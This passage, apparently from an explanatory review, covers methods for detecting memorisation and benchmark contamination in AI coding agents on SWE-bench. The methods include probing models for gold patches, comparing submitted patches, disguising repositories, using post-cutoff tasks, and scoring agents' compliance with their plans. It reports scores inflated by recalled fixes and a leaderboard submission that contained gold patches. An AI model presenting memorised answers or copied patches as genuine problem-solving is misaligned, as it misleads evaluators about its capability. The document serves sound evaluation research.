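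OpenAI found that each of the three models could reproduce details of some tasks, but it didn't publish how many tasks. Its examples prove that memorisation happens in models from several developers, but they don't show how common it is. The same questioning produced rarer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model recited a complete gold patch. This is some evidence that Pro is less contaminated, but its patches are also several times longer, and a long patch is harder to recite even for a model that has seen it.

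### Revealing the issue piece by piece

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common such memories are. In a pilot study on Verified, human experts split each issue into small pieces of information, ordered from general to specific. The model started with the task's ID and a few of the general pieces, without access to the repository, the gold patch or the tests. After each round, the experts compared its answer with the hidden material and looked for correct details that the prompt hadn't yet contained. Then they either revealed more of the issue or pressed the model for more concrete details.

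With the `kernS` task, for example, the model might learn only that a SymPy function crashes on certain text. If it then named `kernS`, the experts would count that as recall of a symbol. If it explained that the function reads `kern` before giving it a value, they would count that as recall of the repair logic. They reserved the highest level for recall of changed lines of code or test details.

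For each model they tested, Chen and colleagues found what they call clear evidence of leakage in more than 65% of the tasks. In more than 18% of the tasks, or at least 90, the leakage extended to the patch or the tests.

Revealing the issue gradually is better than asking a single question because it shows how little the model needed to see before it produced a detail. But the 65% includes tasks where the model named only a file or a symbol, and knowing the project can be enough for that, especially as the experts reveal more of the issue. The 18% is stronger evidence that the model already knew the tasks, although a sufficiently detailed issue may leave only one natural way to write the fix.

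Chen and colleagues describe no control for the pilot. The experts could have gone through the same steps with bugs that maintainers fixed after the models' release, and the rate of apparent recall on those bugs would have shown how much guessing contributes. The main experiment, which renamed and rearranged the repositories' code, did use new tasks as a check. Until someone runs such a control for the pilot, 18% is a reasonable rough estimate of the share of tasks whose fixes these models partly know, and 65% is closer to an upper limit.

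### Comparing submitted patches with the gold patch

The probes so far test the model outside the benchmark. An evaluator can also look for signs of memorization in the patches an agent submitted, which takes little extra work because the patches already exist.

In a 2025 blog post, the SWE-bench team described searching leaderboard submissions for exact copies of the gold patches. Their script removes comments and ignores files that the gold patch doesn't touch. It then checks whether every block of changes in the gold patch appears word for word in the agent's patch. On Verified, the average submission matched the gold patch on 6.7% of tasks, or about 34 of 500, and no normal submission exceeded 13%. The team decided to ask for an explanation whenever a submission exceeds 20%.

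One submission, from an agent called Honeycomb, had far more matches than that, and more matches than solved tasks. Its file contained 2,236 patches instead of 500, and only 16 of the 500 that counted were exact copies. The post's author thinks someone uploaded gold patches with the rest by mistake. The script can thus detect large-scale copying, including accidental copying.

The match rate for ordinary submissions is a poor measure of memorization. The gold patch in the username task changes `$` to `\Z` in two places, and a programmer who chose the same fix would write the same patch. Sometimes the issue supplies the code. Wu and colleagues examined 61 tasks that all top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified solved, even though the fixes were probably not in the models' training data. In 21 of them, the issue suggested the solution. One issue proposed raising a `ValueError`, which is what the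 maintainers did.

A low match rate doesn't rule out memorization either, because a model can reproduce a memorized fix in different code. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent also revises its code over many steps, which can hide the resemblance.

Graded measures of similarity have the same problem unless there is something to compare them with. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) used one in *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark for work other than bug fixing. For each passing patch, they divided the number of added lines it shared with the gold patch by the number of distinct added lines in the two combined. On tasks that ask the agent to reorganise code, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On tasks that ask for new tests, it was only about 0.1.

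Raghavendra and colleagues take the first two figures to mean that agents share a third to a half of their lines with the gold patch, which understates the overlap. If two patches are equally long, a score of 0.51 means that about two thirds of their lines are the same, and 0.35 means about half. An average can also hide a minority of exact copies among patches that have little in common with the gold patch. So the figures don't support the conclusion that agents wrote their solutions independently.

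The higher overlap on refactoring tasks doesn't show memorisation. Refactoring often means moving existing lines to a new file, and any two people who move the same function will add the same lines. Overlap is much lower on test writing, where there is more freedom, which fits this explanation. An overlap score of 0.5 would be unremarkable for a moved function, though it would be suspicious for a new set of tests.

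*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that asks an agent to build a complete program from a written specification, with each of its 186 tasks based on a real GitHub project. The agent starts with an empty folder and no internet access, so it can't copy existing code from its surroundings. This allowed a more telling comparison, in which the researchers measured what share of the 12-token sequences in the agent's code also occurred in the original project.

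| Model | Highest share on any task (%) | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4 | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8 | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5 | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.4 | 0 | 0 |

Chance can't produce a 98% overlap across a whole program. The specifications also leave room for different code, since GPT-5.6 Sol completed 61.2% of the tasks, nearly as many as Fable 5 (65.3%), and its code never overlapped with the original by more than 14.4%. Some of the strongest models of 2026 must therefore have memorised large parts of some public projects almost word for word, although this evidence comes from whole repositories and not SWE-bench fixes.

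Anthropic also screens its own SWE-bench results for memorisation, as it did for Claude Opus 4.7. Notes on the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview explain a version of the method. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a Claude model compares each patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability that the agent's model had memorised the solution. Verbatim code and distinctive comments raise the probability, but the auditing model is supposed to disregard any overlap that a competent programmer would also have produced.

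If the auditor flags a problem for any of the models under comparison, Anthropic removes that problem from every model's score. According to a companion page on SWE-bench, the screen removed 8% to 15% of the problems at a threshold of 0.7, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

This is the only patch comparison that tries to allow for how constrained each fix is, which is the main thing missing from the exact-match script. How well it does this depends on how well a Claude model judges the work of other Claude models, so an evaluator would want to check how often it flags fixes that the agent's model can't have seen. Like every patch comparison, it also misses memories that don't show up in the patch. For example, an agent that remembered only which file to open may write code that looks nothing like the maintainers'.

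### Whether the agent used what the model knew

Even conclusive evidence that a model knows a fix doesn't show that the agent needed that knowledge to solve the task. One way to test this is to compare pass rates on tasks the model has probably seen with pass rates on tasks it probably hasn't.

When Wu and colleagues removed the tasks whose fixes were probably in the training data, the scores of the top ten Verified entries fell by between 5.2% and 11.8% of their original value. The agent OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet, for instance, fell from 70.4% to 62.1%. Scores for models from 2023 fell by as much as 42.5%. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models depend less on memory.

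Part of the drop occurs because the remaining tasks are harder. Annotators estimated that an engineer would need one to four hours for 8% of all Verified tasks, but for 14% of the remaining ones. Weighting the results by the original mix of difficulty gives OpenHands a score of 65.1%, which removes over a third of its drop. For the top entry, TRAE, the drop shrinks from about four points to about one. Wu and colleagues also found a relative drop of at least 20% on the one-to-four-hour tasks alone, which they take as a sign that models rely on memory when a bug is difficult. They may be right, but only 25 such tasks remained for most entries, so a few lucky or unlucky results would change the figure.

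A model can fail a task even if it has seen the fix. In 30 tasks, all of the top ten entries failed although the fix was probably in their training data. In 16 of these, the agents changed the wrong part of the code. One Django bug required changing a single line in the function `_get_timezone_name`, but the model edited a different function.

Ding and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Fable 5's success rate was 0.6 points lower on tasks where more than half of its code matched the original than on the rest. In the same comparison, Opus 5's rate was 9.6 points higher and Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher. With only 24 to 30 tasks in each group, none of these differences is large enough to rule out chance. The projects that a model remembers best may also be easier or harder than the others.

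These averages suggest that memory adds a few points, not tens, to a strong model's score on Verified. They don't show which passes are due to memory. To look for those, the evaluator can go back to the tasks with overly strict tests.

One of the 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 passed, django-14725, was to add a way to stop a set of web forms from creating new records. The hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. In its reasoning during the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had this parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and noted that the code it was working on might be older than that.

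OpenAI quotes the reasoning for only this one of the 31 passes. In some of the others, GPT-5.2 may have guessed a name that fits the project's naming conventions, or the task may have been more feasible than the reviewers thought. Still, 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, so an evaluator should read every pass of this kind.

To judge a particular agent, the evaluator should question its model about the Verified tasks and about fixes that the same 12 projects made after the model's training ended. The success rate on the new fixes shows how often the model can answer correctly from project knowledge and guessing, so only the amount by which the success rate on the Verified tasks exceeds it counts as evidence of memorisation. The two sets should have issues of similar length and fixes of similar size. The model should answer without the agent's tools, so that it can't look anything up.

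The evaluator can then read the trajectories of the tasks the model seems to know, looking for a specific detail, such as `get_annotation` or `edit_only`, that the agent uses before it has read anything that could have suggested it. Repeated independent attempts can help show whether the detail was a lucky guess. If an agent finds the right function through an ordinary search and tries two wrong repairs before the right one, the evaluator has good reason to credit it with solving the problem, even if its model could also have recited the patch.

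## Changing the code and the tasks to see what the score depends on

Comparing pass rates on tasks a model has and hasn't seen doesn't isolate the effect of memorization, because one group of tasks is usually harder than the other. An experimenter can avoid this problem by keeping the same task and changing only details the model may have memorized, such as file names, function names and the wording of the issue. If the pass rate falls, the agent was relying on at least one of those details.

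### Disguising a repository

Chen and colleagues, who ran the pilot study that revealed issues piece by piece, built a tool called SchrodingerRepo for this purpose. It uses a random seed to disguise each Verified task before showing it to the agent, so that no developer is likely to have trained a model on that version. The disguise has four levels, which the researchers can apply separately or together.

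At the first level, one language model rewords and reorders the issue text and drops incidental details, a second checks that no requirement was lost, and a human engineer reviews the result.

The second level renames the project's own files, modules, classes and functions. The tool splits each name into words and replaces each word consistently. For example, Django's class `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, with `Query` also changed to `Ledger` in every other name. Names from Python itself or outside libraries stay the same. A translator converts everything the agent reads into the new names and converts the agent's commands back before they run, so the files on the machine don't change at this level.

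The third level shuffles the order of functions and classes within a file, and of methods within a class, as far as Python allows. At the fourth level, an AI agent rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same and keeps the bug. To save computing time, Chen and colleagues shuffled only the files that the gold patch changes and rewrote only the parts of the code it touches.

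After the third and fourth levels, they ran the official tests on each altered repository. They kept it only if the PASS_TO_PASS tests still passed and the FAIL_TO_PASS tests still failed, so the bug was still there and, as far as the tests could detect, nothing else had broken. Reviewers also compared 100 random tasks at each level with the originals and judged that both versions gave the agent equivalent information. For grading, the tool converts the agent's final files back into a patch for the original repository.

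The agents ran in mini-SWE-agent, and the results for disguised tasks are averages over three different disguises. These are the percentages of Verified tasks resolved:

| Version of the tasks | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 |
| Issue reworded | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
| Names replaced | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 |
| Definitions reordered | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 |
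| Code rewritten | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 |
| All four changes | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 |

With all four changes, the three models lost between 6.0 and 11.2 points. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points (from 56.7% to 42.3%), but Chen and colleagues ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage in their pilot. They don't report whether the other three models lost more on those 300 tasks than on the remaining 200, which would have been a good test of whether the drops come from memory.

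Renaming lowered pass rates by far the most, and it accounts for DeepSeek's entire drop. Rewording the issue barely changed the pass rates, although DeepSeek took a third more actions with the reworded issues.

The full disguise also roughly doubled the number of actions agents took per task, from 11 to 20 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 46 to 100 for DeepSeek. More than 80% of the additional actions were exploration, meaning moving around the directories, searching, reading files and running small experiments to see how the code behaves. Chen and colleagues give this breakdown only for the additional actions. If exploration already took up most of the original runs, the disguise may simply have made the agents take more actions of every kind.

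They also suggest that agents that explore more are less affected, since DeepSeek took many actions and lost the fewest points. But Gemini took even more actions than DeepSeek on the original tasks and lost the most points, though on tasks chosen for leakage.

### One Django bug under two sets of names

The task django-11999 shows what the extra actions are used for. When a database field called `FOO` has a fixed set of choices, Django creates a method, `get_FOO_display()`, that returns the readable label of the current choice. A user had written their own version and found that Django overwrote it.

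In the original repository, the agent searched Django's database code for `get_.*_display` and immediately found the line that installs the method. Django installs it without checking whether the class already has one, so the agent added the check. The run took 37 actions.

In the disguised repository, the same line created a method called `render_%s_label`, and the file `django/db/models/fields/__init__.py` had become `working_repository/storage_engine/object_models/entries/__init__.py`. The agent listed the Python files, looked through the directory tree, and searched the source code and tests for display-related methods. Even after it found the right place, it kept reading tests and configuration files and reproduced the bug in a small example to make sure. It submitted the same patch as before, after 217 actions.

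The agent solved this bug without the familiar names, so we shouldn't attribute its original pass to memory alone. But the limit was 250 actions, and a slightly slower run would have ended with no patch. Some of the points the models lost under the disguise may therefore come from agents that ran out of actions on the way to a correct fix.

The search is also odd because the agent was looking for "display" in code that now said "label". If the issue still contained the ordinary word "display", the renaming had removed a link between the issue and the code that a newcomer to Django would have used too.

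### Whether renaming hides memories or information

Programmers choose names to tell readers what the code does. `QuerySet` suggests a set of database queries, whereas `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting software, so even an engineer who had never seen Django would find the renamed version harder. The fall in score after renaming could therefore reflect the loss of this information as well as the agent's failure to recognize code it had memorized.

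Chen and colleagues tested whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder by running GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks from the March 2026 edition of SWE-rebench, all newer than the model. If it does, the model should also do worse on these tasks when they are disguised. It resolved 17.27% of them both with and without the full disguise.

That result is weaker than it looks, because 17.27% of 110 tasks is only 19. On Verified, the disguise reduced GPT-5.4-mini's passes by about a quarter. A proportional drop here would be four or five tasks, which ordinary variation between runs could hide. The tasks the model solved were probably the easy ones, where the issue nearly identifies the faulty line and names matter less. Chen and colleagues also tested only this model. Several others were resolving more than half of SWE-rebench's tasks in early 2026, and a stronger model would have had more passes to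 lose.

The number of actions is better evidence because it draws on all 110 tasks, not just the 19. With the code disguised, GPT-5.4-mini took 8% more actions on the new tasks and 76% more on the old ones from Verified. If bad names were the main problem, it is hard to see why they would slow the agent so much more on the old tasks.

Even so, the control doesn't show what the agent had been relying on. Unlike the tasks in Verified, the new ones have recent fixes and come mostly from repositories less famous than Django. On Verified, the agent could have relied on its memory of particular fixes, or just on its general knowledge of where things are in Django. Chen and colleagues report that the extra cost on the new tasks was larger in well-known, long-standing repositories, which favours the second explanation.

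Two further experiments would help. One would disguise bugs from Django and SymPy that are recent enough that the model's training data includes the project but can't include the fix. The other would replace the original names with equally informative ones, such as `LookupCollection` for `QuerySet`.

Until someone runs them, the falls of 6 to 14 points are best read as an upper limit on how much these models gain from familiar code. Reordering the definitions and rewriting the code lowered scores by 0.8 to 3.4 points. Both changes leave the names alone, so lost information is less likely to have caused these smaller falls. They are close to the few points suggested by comparing seen and unseen tasks, although the two changes affected only a small part of each repository.

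### Asking for a fix without showing the code

In *The Recall Trap*, Adkins and Trapaidze (2026) studied how best to choose code snippets for a model, but one of their results is relevant to memory. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol the issue and 12 snippets from the repository, with no tools, and asked for a patch in a single reply. To change existing code, the model had to quote the exact lines it was replacing.

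In 60 of the tasks, none of the snippets came from the file that the gold patch changes, but the model still resolved nine of them (15.0%). It resolved 37.3% of the 359 tasks where the snippets included part of the right file but not the lines that needed changing. It resolved 67.9% of the 78 tasks where the snippets contained all of those lines.

To edit a file it hasn't seen, a model must have memorized part of it, unless the issue quotes it. Some of the nine passes may come from a fix in a different file, and in the larger group the model could sometimes add new code next to lines it had been shown. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol probably remembers some of these repositories well enough to fix them without seeing the files it edits. The model needs to know the old code to do this, and it could have learned that from any copy of the project, but it still has to work out the fix.

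An issue that names the faulty function makes it easier both to find the right snippet and to fix the bug, so the rise from 15.0% to 67.9% doesn't measure how much seeing the code helps.

### Collecting tasks that are newer than the model

Disguising old tasks may also change them in other ways, so an evaluator can use new tasks instead. Two projects automated the slow work of turning recent GitHub issues into tasks.

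Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 repositories and filtered them to about 153,400 candidates. The main obstacle was getting each project to install and run. They had a language model read the project's files and write installation instructions, which worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. As in SWE-bench, they then ran the tests before and after the real fix. This produced 21,336 tasks, mostly for training, from 3,468 repositories. They selected 294 tasks from 169 repositories for the benchmark.

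They run every model in the same simple scaffold, five times per task, and mark a result as potentially contaminated if any of the issues are older than the model's release. This rule is cautious because training data usually ends some months before release.

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWE-bench Live, which works in a similar way. An AI agent sets up each project and can install only library versions no newer than the code to be fixed, since later versions often break old code. The researchers repeat the tests several times and drop tasks whose results vary. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, and they planned to add more every month. The additions are essential because the first release covers issues from January 2024 to April 2025, all of which today's models may have trained on.

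In 2025, both groups found lower scores on the newer tasks. The December 2024 version of DeepSeek-V3 resolved 35.2% of the tasks in Verified but 21.9% of SWE-rebench's tasks from March and April 2025. The other six open models that Badertdinov and colleagues compared also did worse on the new tasks, though Qwen2.5-72B fell only from 11.3% to 9.3%. Zhang and colleagues found that the same agent with the same model consistently did worse on Live. They suggest that models may be overfitted to the older benchmark.

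However, neither project had people screen its tasks the way OpenAI did for Verified. Badertdinov and colleagues warn that some of their tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, which would lower every score. They trained a model to predict whether a task's tests are fair, and it agreed with the human labels 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer.

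The 2026 results show how much the scores depend on the particular set of tasks. AI-Radar, a news site, reported SWE-rebench's figures for January, and AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* gives those for February:

| Model | January, 48 tasks (%) | February, 57 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 51.0 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1 | 62.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6 | 54.6 |
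| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0 | 54.4 |

The same models gained between 13 and 21 points from one month to the next. A change in the setup may explain part of the gain. According to AI Productivity, another news site, the February update replaced an 80-step limit with a limit on the amount of text and removed worked demonstrations from the prompt. Whatever the cause, a 15-point difference between Verified and one month of fresh tasks may have nothing to do with contamination.

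AI Productivity also notes that the leading models all score around 80% on the older benchmark but are nearly six points apart on fresh tasks, and suggests that this gap hints at how some of them got their scores. With 57 tasks, six points is between three and four tasks, which is too few to support that conclusion about any model. There is also some evidence that the two benchmarks rank models similarly. According to SWE-rebench's leaderboard notes, Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored slightly higher than the larger Gemini 3 Pro Preview (57.6% against 56.5%), as it did in Google's own results on Verified.

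### Old code in new repositories

A task can be newer than the model and still contain material that the model has memorised. Wu and colleagues encountered this when they tested BenchChecker, their method for detecting whether a model trained on a repository. They needed repositories that their test models could not have seen, so for each of two programming languages they chose 100 created after the training data ended. Any of these that BenchChecker identified as training data was a false alarm.

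Code reuse caused 90.3% of the false alarms. For example, one new repository, a business application, had copied standard code from an older framework, including the rare name `AuthorizationScope`. The models completed that name correctly because they had seen the older code. Most of the new repositories didn't set off a false alarm, so the figure doesn't mean that 90.3% of them contain memorised code.

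A model may have been trained on much of the code surrounding an issue, even if the issue was opened after the model's training cutoff. Occasionally it may also have been trained on the fix, if the maintainers copied it from another project that had the same bug earlier. Before treating a task as unseen, an evaluator can search older public code for distinctive lines from the gold patch.

BenchChecker can also miss contamination. It looks for each fix in the last version of the repository before the model's training ended, so it overlooks fixes that maintainers had removed or rewritten by then but that survived in older copies. These made up 87.0% of the contaminated fixes it missed. The tasks it keeps are therefore only probably clean.

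### Rewriting issues as ordinary requests

Fresh tasks from GitHub still look like SWE-bench tasks, with a detailed issue and hidden tests, so they can't show whether an agent is overfitted to that format. To test that, the evaluator has to change how the task is presented.

Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, first examined 718 opening requests from real sessions with coding agents. They found that 88% contained only a statement of the problem, sometimes with incidental details such as a link, compared with 7% of the issues in Verified and Pro. Most of the real requests were also casually written.

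The researchers then had a language model sort the sentences of each benchmark issue by the kind of information they contain. For a bug, the categories were the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce it, the software environment and anything else. They selected 381 tasks whose descriptions had every category, rewrote them in a casual style, and made versions that left out some of the information. They copied any code and error messages in the remaining text word for word.

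All seven models scored lower when the tasks looked like real requests, by 4.0 to 8.0 points and by 6.4 on average. Scores fell more for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for requests for new features (3.7).

A more detailed experiment with four of the models suggests that this is not overfitting to the format, although it looks similar. Changing only the style of the bug reports made no difference on average, and doing the same for feature requests lowered the score by 1.8 points, within chance variation. On bug fixes, leaving out the incidental details, the environment and the reproduction steps together lowered the score by another 1.8 points. Leaving out the desired behaviour as well lowered it by a further 8.0.

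The agents coped without the reproduction steps, whereas an agent that had only learned to paste the snippet from the issue and patch the line it points to would probably have struggled. Removing the desired behaviour is different because the hidden tests check for it, and an agent that has to guess what the user wants will sometimes guess wrong, as would a human engineer. Most of the 6.4 points therefore seem to come from requests that no longer contain enough information, which makes the tasks harder.

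Together with Chen and colleagues' reworded issues, this is fairly good evidence that current agents don't depend on the exact wording of an issue. The evidence is weaker for the strongest models, since the seven models tested included none of the leading ones of 2026. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) changes the format further by giving the agent its task in conversation with a simulated user, which also tests whether the agent can ask for information it lacks.

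The shortened issues can also help detect memorized fixes. If the hidden tests require a choice that the shortened issue doesn't mention and the code doesn't suggest, an agent that keeps making that choice may be remembering the fix. Passing when given only the problem statement is not suspicious in itself. The four models still resolved between 45% and 48% of the bug fixes that way, and for many bugs, such as the `kernS` crash, it is clear what the user wants.

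### Telling contamination, overfitting and difficulty apart

A lower score on new tasks is compatible with all three explanations. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs old bugs from the benchmark's repositories, new bugs from the same repositories, and new bugs from other, similar projects. All the tasks should have passed the same screening and need fixes of similar size, and the agent should use the same scaffold throughout.

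| Result | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent does worse on new bugs than on old ones in the same repositories | Contamination, if the new bugs are no harder |
| The agent does equally well on old and new bugs in the same repositories, but worse in other projects | Overfitting to the repositories |
| The agent does worse when the issue has a different form but the same information | Overfitting to the task format |
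| All models do worse on the new bugs, including models whose training ended before either set appeared | Harder tasks |

Liang and colleagues made the first two comparisons with their file-naming probe, and the results looked more like contamination than overfitting. Naming a file is only one part of fixing a bug, though, so the comparisons are worth repeating with pass rates.

The last row of the table is the best check on difficulty. For example, four of the models that Badertdinov and colleagues tested date from 2024, so their training data cannot include the tasks from January 2025 or those from March and April. All four did slightly better on the later set, so it was probably no harder. The score of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in mid-April 2025, fell from 31.1% on the earlier set to 26.7% on the later one.

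GPT-4.1's drop may just be chance, though it looks like contamination of the January tasks. OpenAI gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2024, so its training data should not include any of them. DeepSeek's March 2025 model had more opportunity than the 2024 models to see those tasks, but it did about equally well on both sets.

DeepSeek-V3 is a more convincing example of contamination. Its December 2024 version scored 38% lower, in relative terms, on SWE-rebench's fresh tasks than on Verified. Wu and colleagues found almost the same relative fall, 37%, within Verified when they removed the tasks whose fixes were probably in the model's training data. The remaining tasks come from the same 12 repositories and went through the same human screening. Difficulty doesn't explain most of the fall either, because the score still fell by 30% among the quickest fixes and by 33% among those that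 would take an engineer 15 minutes to an hour.

For this model, exposure to the fixes could explain nearly the whole gap between old and new tasks, leaving little for overfitting to the repositories to explain. The close match is partly luck, because the two groups used different scaffolds and only 38 passes remained after the filtering. The result doesn't apply to newer models, which lost far less after the same filtering.

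GPT-5.4-mini's results point more towards difficulty. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, it resolved 46.8% of the Verified tasks in their original form, 35.6% when they were disguised, and 17.27% of the new SWE-rebench tasks, all with the same scaffold. Even if the disguise removed only familiarity, it explains just 11 of the 30 points between the original Verified tasks and the new ones. The model may have recognised some fixes despite the disguise, but harder or faulty tasks more likely explain most of the remaining gap.

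An agent can also do equally well on all of these tasks because it always follows the same steps, whatever the task or the instructions. To find this habit, the evaluator has to compare the agent's instructions with what it did, because changing the code or the issue won't reveal it.

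## Measuring whether an agent followed its plan

An agent's plan is the ordered list of steps its prompt gives it to follow. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark paper, includes a version of SWE-agent's prompt that adds a final step to the standard plan, thinking about edge cases. The first step, reading the relevant code, is worded as a suggestion ("it might be a good idea"), while the others are instructions.

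Developers include a plan so that the model doesn't have to work out its strategy again each time it chooses a command. The steps are also good practice. For example, a programmer who makes `kernS` crash before fixing it knows that the bug is real, and can run the same string after the fix to see whether the crash is gone.

SWE-agent doesn't enforce the plan. It runs whatever command the model issues and accepts a patch even if the agent has skipped every other step. Liu and colleagues suspect that the plan also loses influence during a long run, as file contents and error messages pile up after it in the model's context.

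A scaffold could enforce the plan. In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that can block an agent from submitting a patch it hasn't validated. But a complete run under such a monitor would not be evidence that the model follows instructions on its own.

### Turning commands into phases

To compare a run with the plan, Liu and colleagues condense the plan into four phases: navigation (N), reproduction (R), patch (P) and validation (V). A program then labels each of the agent's actions based on the command, the kind of file involved, and whether the agent has already edited the project's source code.

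| Action | Before the first source edit | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching or reading source code | N | N |
| Writing or running a new test | R | V |
| Editing source code | P | P |
| Running the project's existing tests | Outside the plan | Outside the plan |
| Submitting the patch | No phase | No phase |

A test run counts as reproduction before the first edit and as validation after it, because its purpose changes from confirming the bug to checking the repair. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) shows a case from Astropy. The agent wrote a script that triggered the bug and ran it before editing the source code. It ran the same command again right after the edit, and this second run has a different label.

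The rules for labelling commands originated with Liu, Chen and colleagues. Two of them and GPT-5 separately labelled every type of command, and the two humans settled disagreements. All the annotators noted that some commands can serve different purposes, such as `cat`, which usually displays a file but can also create one. Their scheme had a single phase, localisation, for both reading code and reproducing the bug. The newer study splits this phase in two, which separates agents that only read the code from those that also tried to reproduce the bug.

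The rules are crude in places. Any edit to the source code counts as a patch, even if it only adds a print statement to help find the bug. If an agent added one to `kernS` before first running the crashing string, that test would count as validation, and the agent would appear to have skipped reproduction. Failed edits also count as patches, so the patch phase of one run on django-10973 includes two failed attempts at an edit.

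Running existing tests is not part of SWE-agent's plan because its prompt calls only for new ones. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the agent to get the repository's tests running before it looks for the relevant files. Running existing tests follows the plan in that prompt but adds a step to SWE-agent's, so the evaluator has to take the list of phases from the prompt the agent received.

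### From a log to a short string

Before labeling anything, the program converts the raw log into a graph, which Liu, Chen and colleagues call a Graphectory. Each distinct action, such as opening a particular file, is one node, and arrows connect the actions in the order the agent took them. If the agent repeats an action, the arrow leads back to the existing node, forming a loop. A second set of links records which directory contains each file and which file contains each block of code. When an agent chains several shell commands in one step, the program separates them before building the graph.

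The graphs are far smaller than the logs. Across 3,973 runs on SWE-bench Verified, Jyu and colleagues report an average of 35,664 lines per log and about 35 nodes per graph.

Liu, Chen and colleagues write the phase of each action as a letter, in chronological order, and call the resulting string a Langutory. A letter that repeats consecutively appears once, with a count. For the successful DeepSeek-R1 run described earlier, the string is N R₂ P V₃ P V, where R₂ stands for writing and running the first test and V₃ for the broader test after the edit. The final submission has no letter.

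Liu and colleagues checked the labels on 320 actions, the first action of every phase in 20 runs from each of four models. Agreement between raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.99, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With four equally common labels, a kappa of 0.99 means the raters agreed more than 99% of the time.

Checking the first action in each phase makes sense, because the scores for completeness and order depend only on when each phase first occurs. But a sample of actions the program recognised can't be used to find the ones it missed. The total is exactly four actions per run, so the sampled runs apparently contained all four phases. The labels that most need checking are in the other runs, where a phase seems to be absent. The sample also left out actions that ran existing tests, which affect the score too. And the raters could agree that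 an action was an attempt to reproduce the issue even if the test was useless.

An evaluator can fill part of this gap by reading some of the runs that lack a phase. Jyu and colleagues' viewer, which displays the graphs with the original log behind each node, may speed this up. In a small trial, five people had ten minutes to find features in a set of 25 runs, such as a command repeated at least 20 times. They gave 21 correct answers out of 25 with the viewer and 2 out of 25 with SWE-agent's text-based one. The trial probably overstates the viewer's advantage, since repeated commands are easy to see in a graph and everyone used the text-based tool first.

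### The four formulas

Plan compliance combines three scores. Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan, *m* the number of phases in it, and *L* the set of phases that occur in the run.

Plan phase compliance (PPC) is the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out at least once:

*PPC* = |Φ ∩ *L*| / |Φ|

Plan order compliance (POC) measures whether the phases first occurred in the right order. For each planned phase, in the order of the plan, write down the step at which it first occurs, leaving out any phase that never does. This gives the numbers *i*₁, *i*₂ and so on. LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, meaning the most numbers one can keep, without rearranging them, so that each is larger than the one before:

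*POC* = LIS(*i*₁, …, *i*ₘ) / *m*

Plan phase fidelity (PPF) falls when the agent does things that aren't in the plan. It divides the number of planned phases by the number of different phases that are in the plan, the run or both:

*PPF* = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ *L*|

The overall score, plan compliance (PC), is the geometric mean of the three:

*PC* = (*PPC* · *POC* · *PPF*)^(1/3)

The DeepSeek-R1 run above scores 1 on every metric. All four phases occur, so PPC is 1. They first occur at steps 1, 2, 4 and 5, an increasing sequence of four, so POC is 4/4. Nothing falls outside the plan, so PPF and PC are also 1.

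Liu and colleagues contrast it with a run in which the agent spent four steps on reproduction before it looked at the code. In the order of the plan, navigation first occurs at step 5, reproduction at step 1, the patch at step 8 and validation at step 10. The longest increasing subsequence has three of these four numbers (1, 8, 10), so POC is 3/4. PPC and PPF are both 1, so PC is the cube root of 0.75, or about 0.91. The agent had to keep rewriting its reproduction script, and its final patch failed.

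In another failed run, the agent looked at the code for three steps, made one edit and submitted. The run contains two of the four planned phases, so PPC is 2/4. POC is also 2/4 because it divides by all four planned phases, even though the two that occurred were in the right order. PPF is 1 because the agent did nothing outside the plan. PC is the cube root of 0.25, about 0.63.

Suppose the DeepSeek-R1 agent had also run the project's existing tests before submitting. PPC and POC would still be 1, but the run would contain five kinds of phase, only four of them planned, so PPF would be 4/5 and PC about 0.93.

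The table adds a run that skips only reproduction:

| Phases in order of first occurrence | PPC | POC | PPF | PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, R, P, V | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
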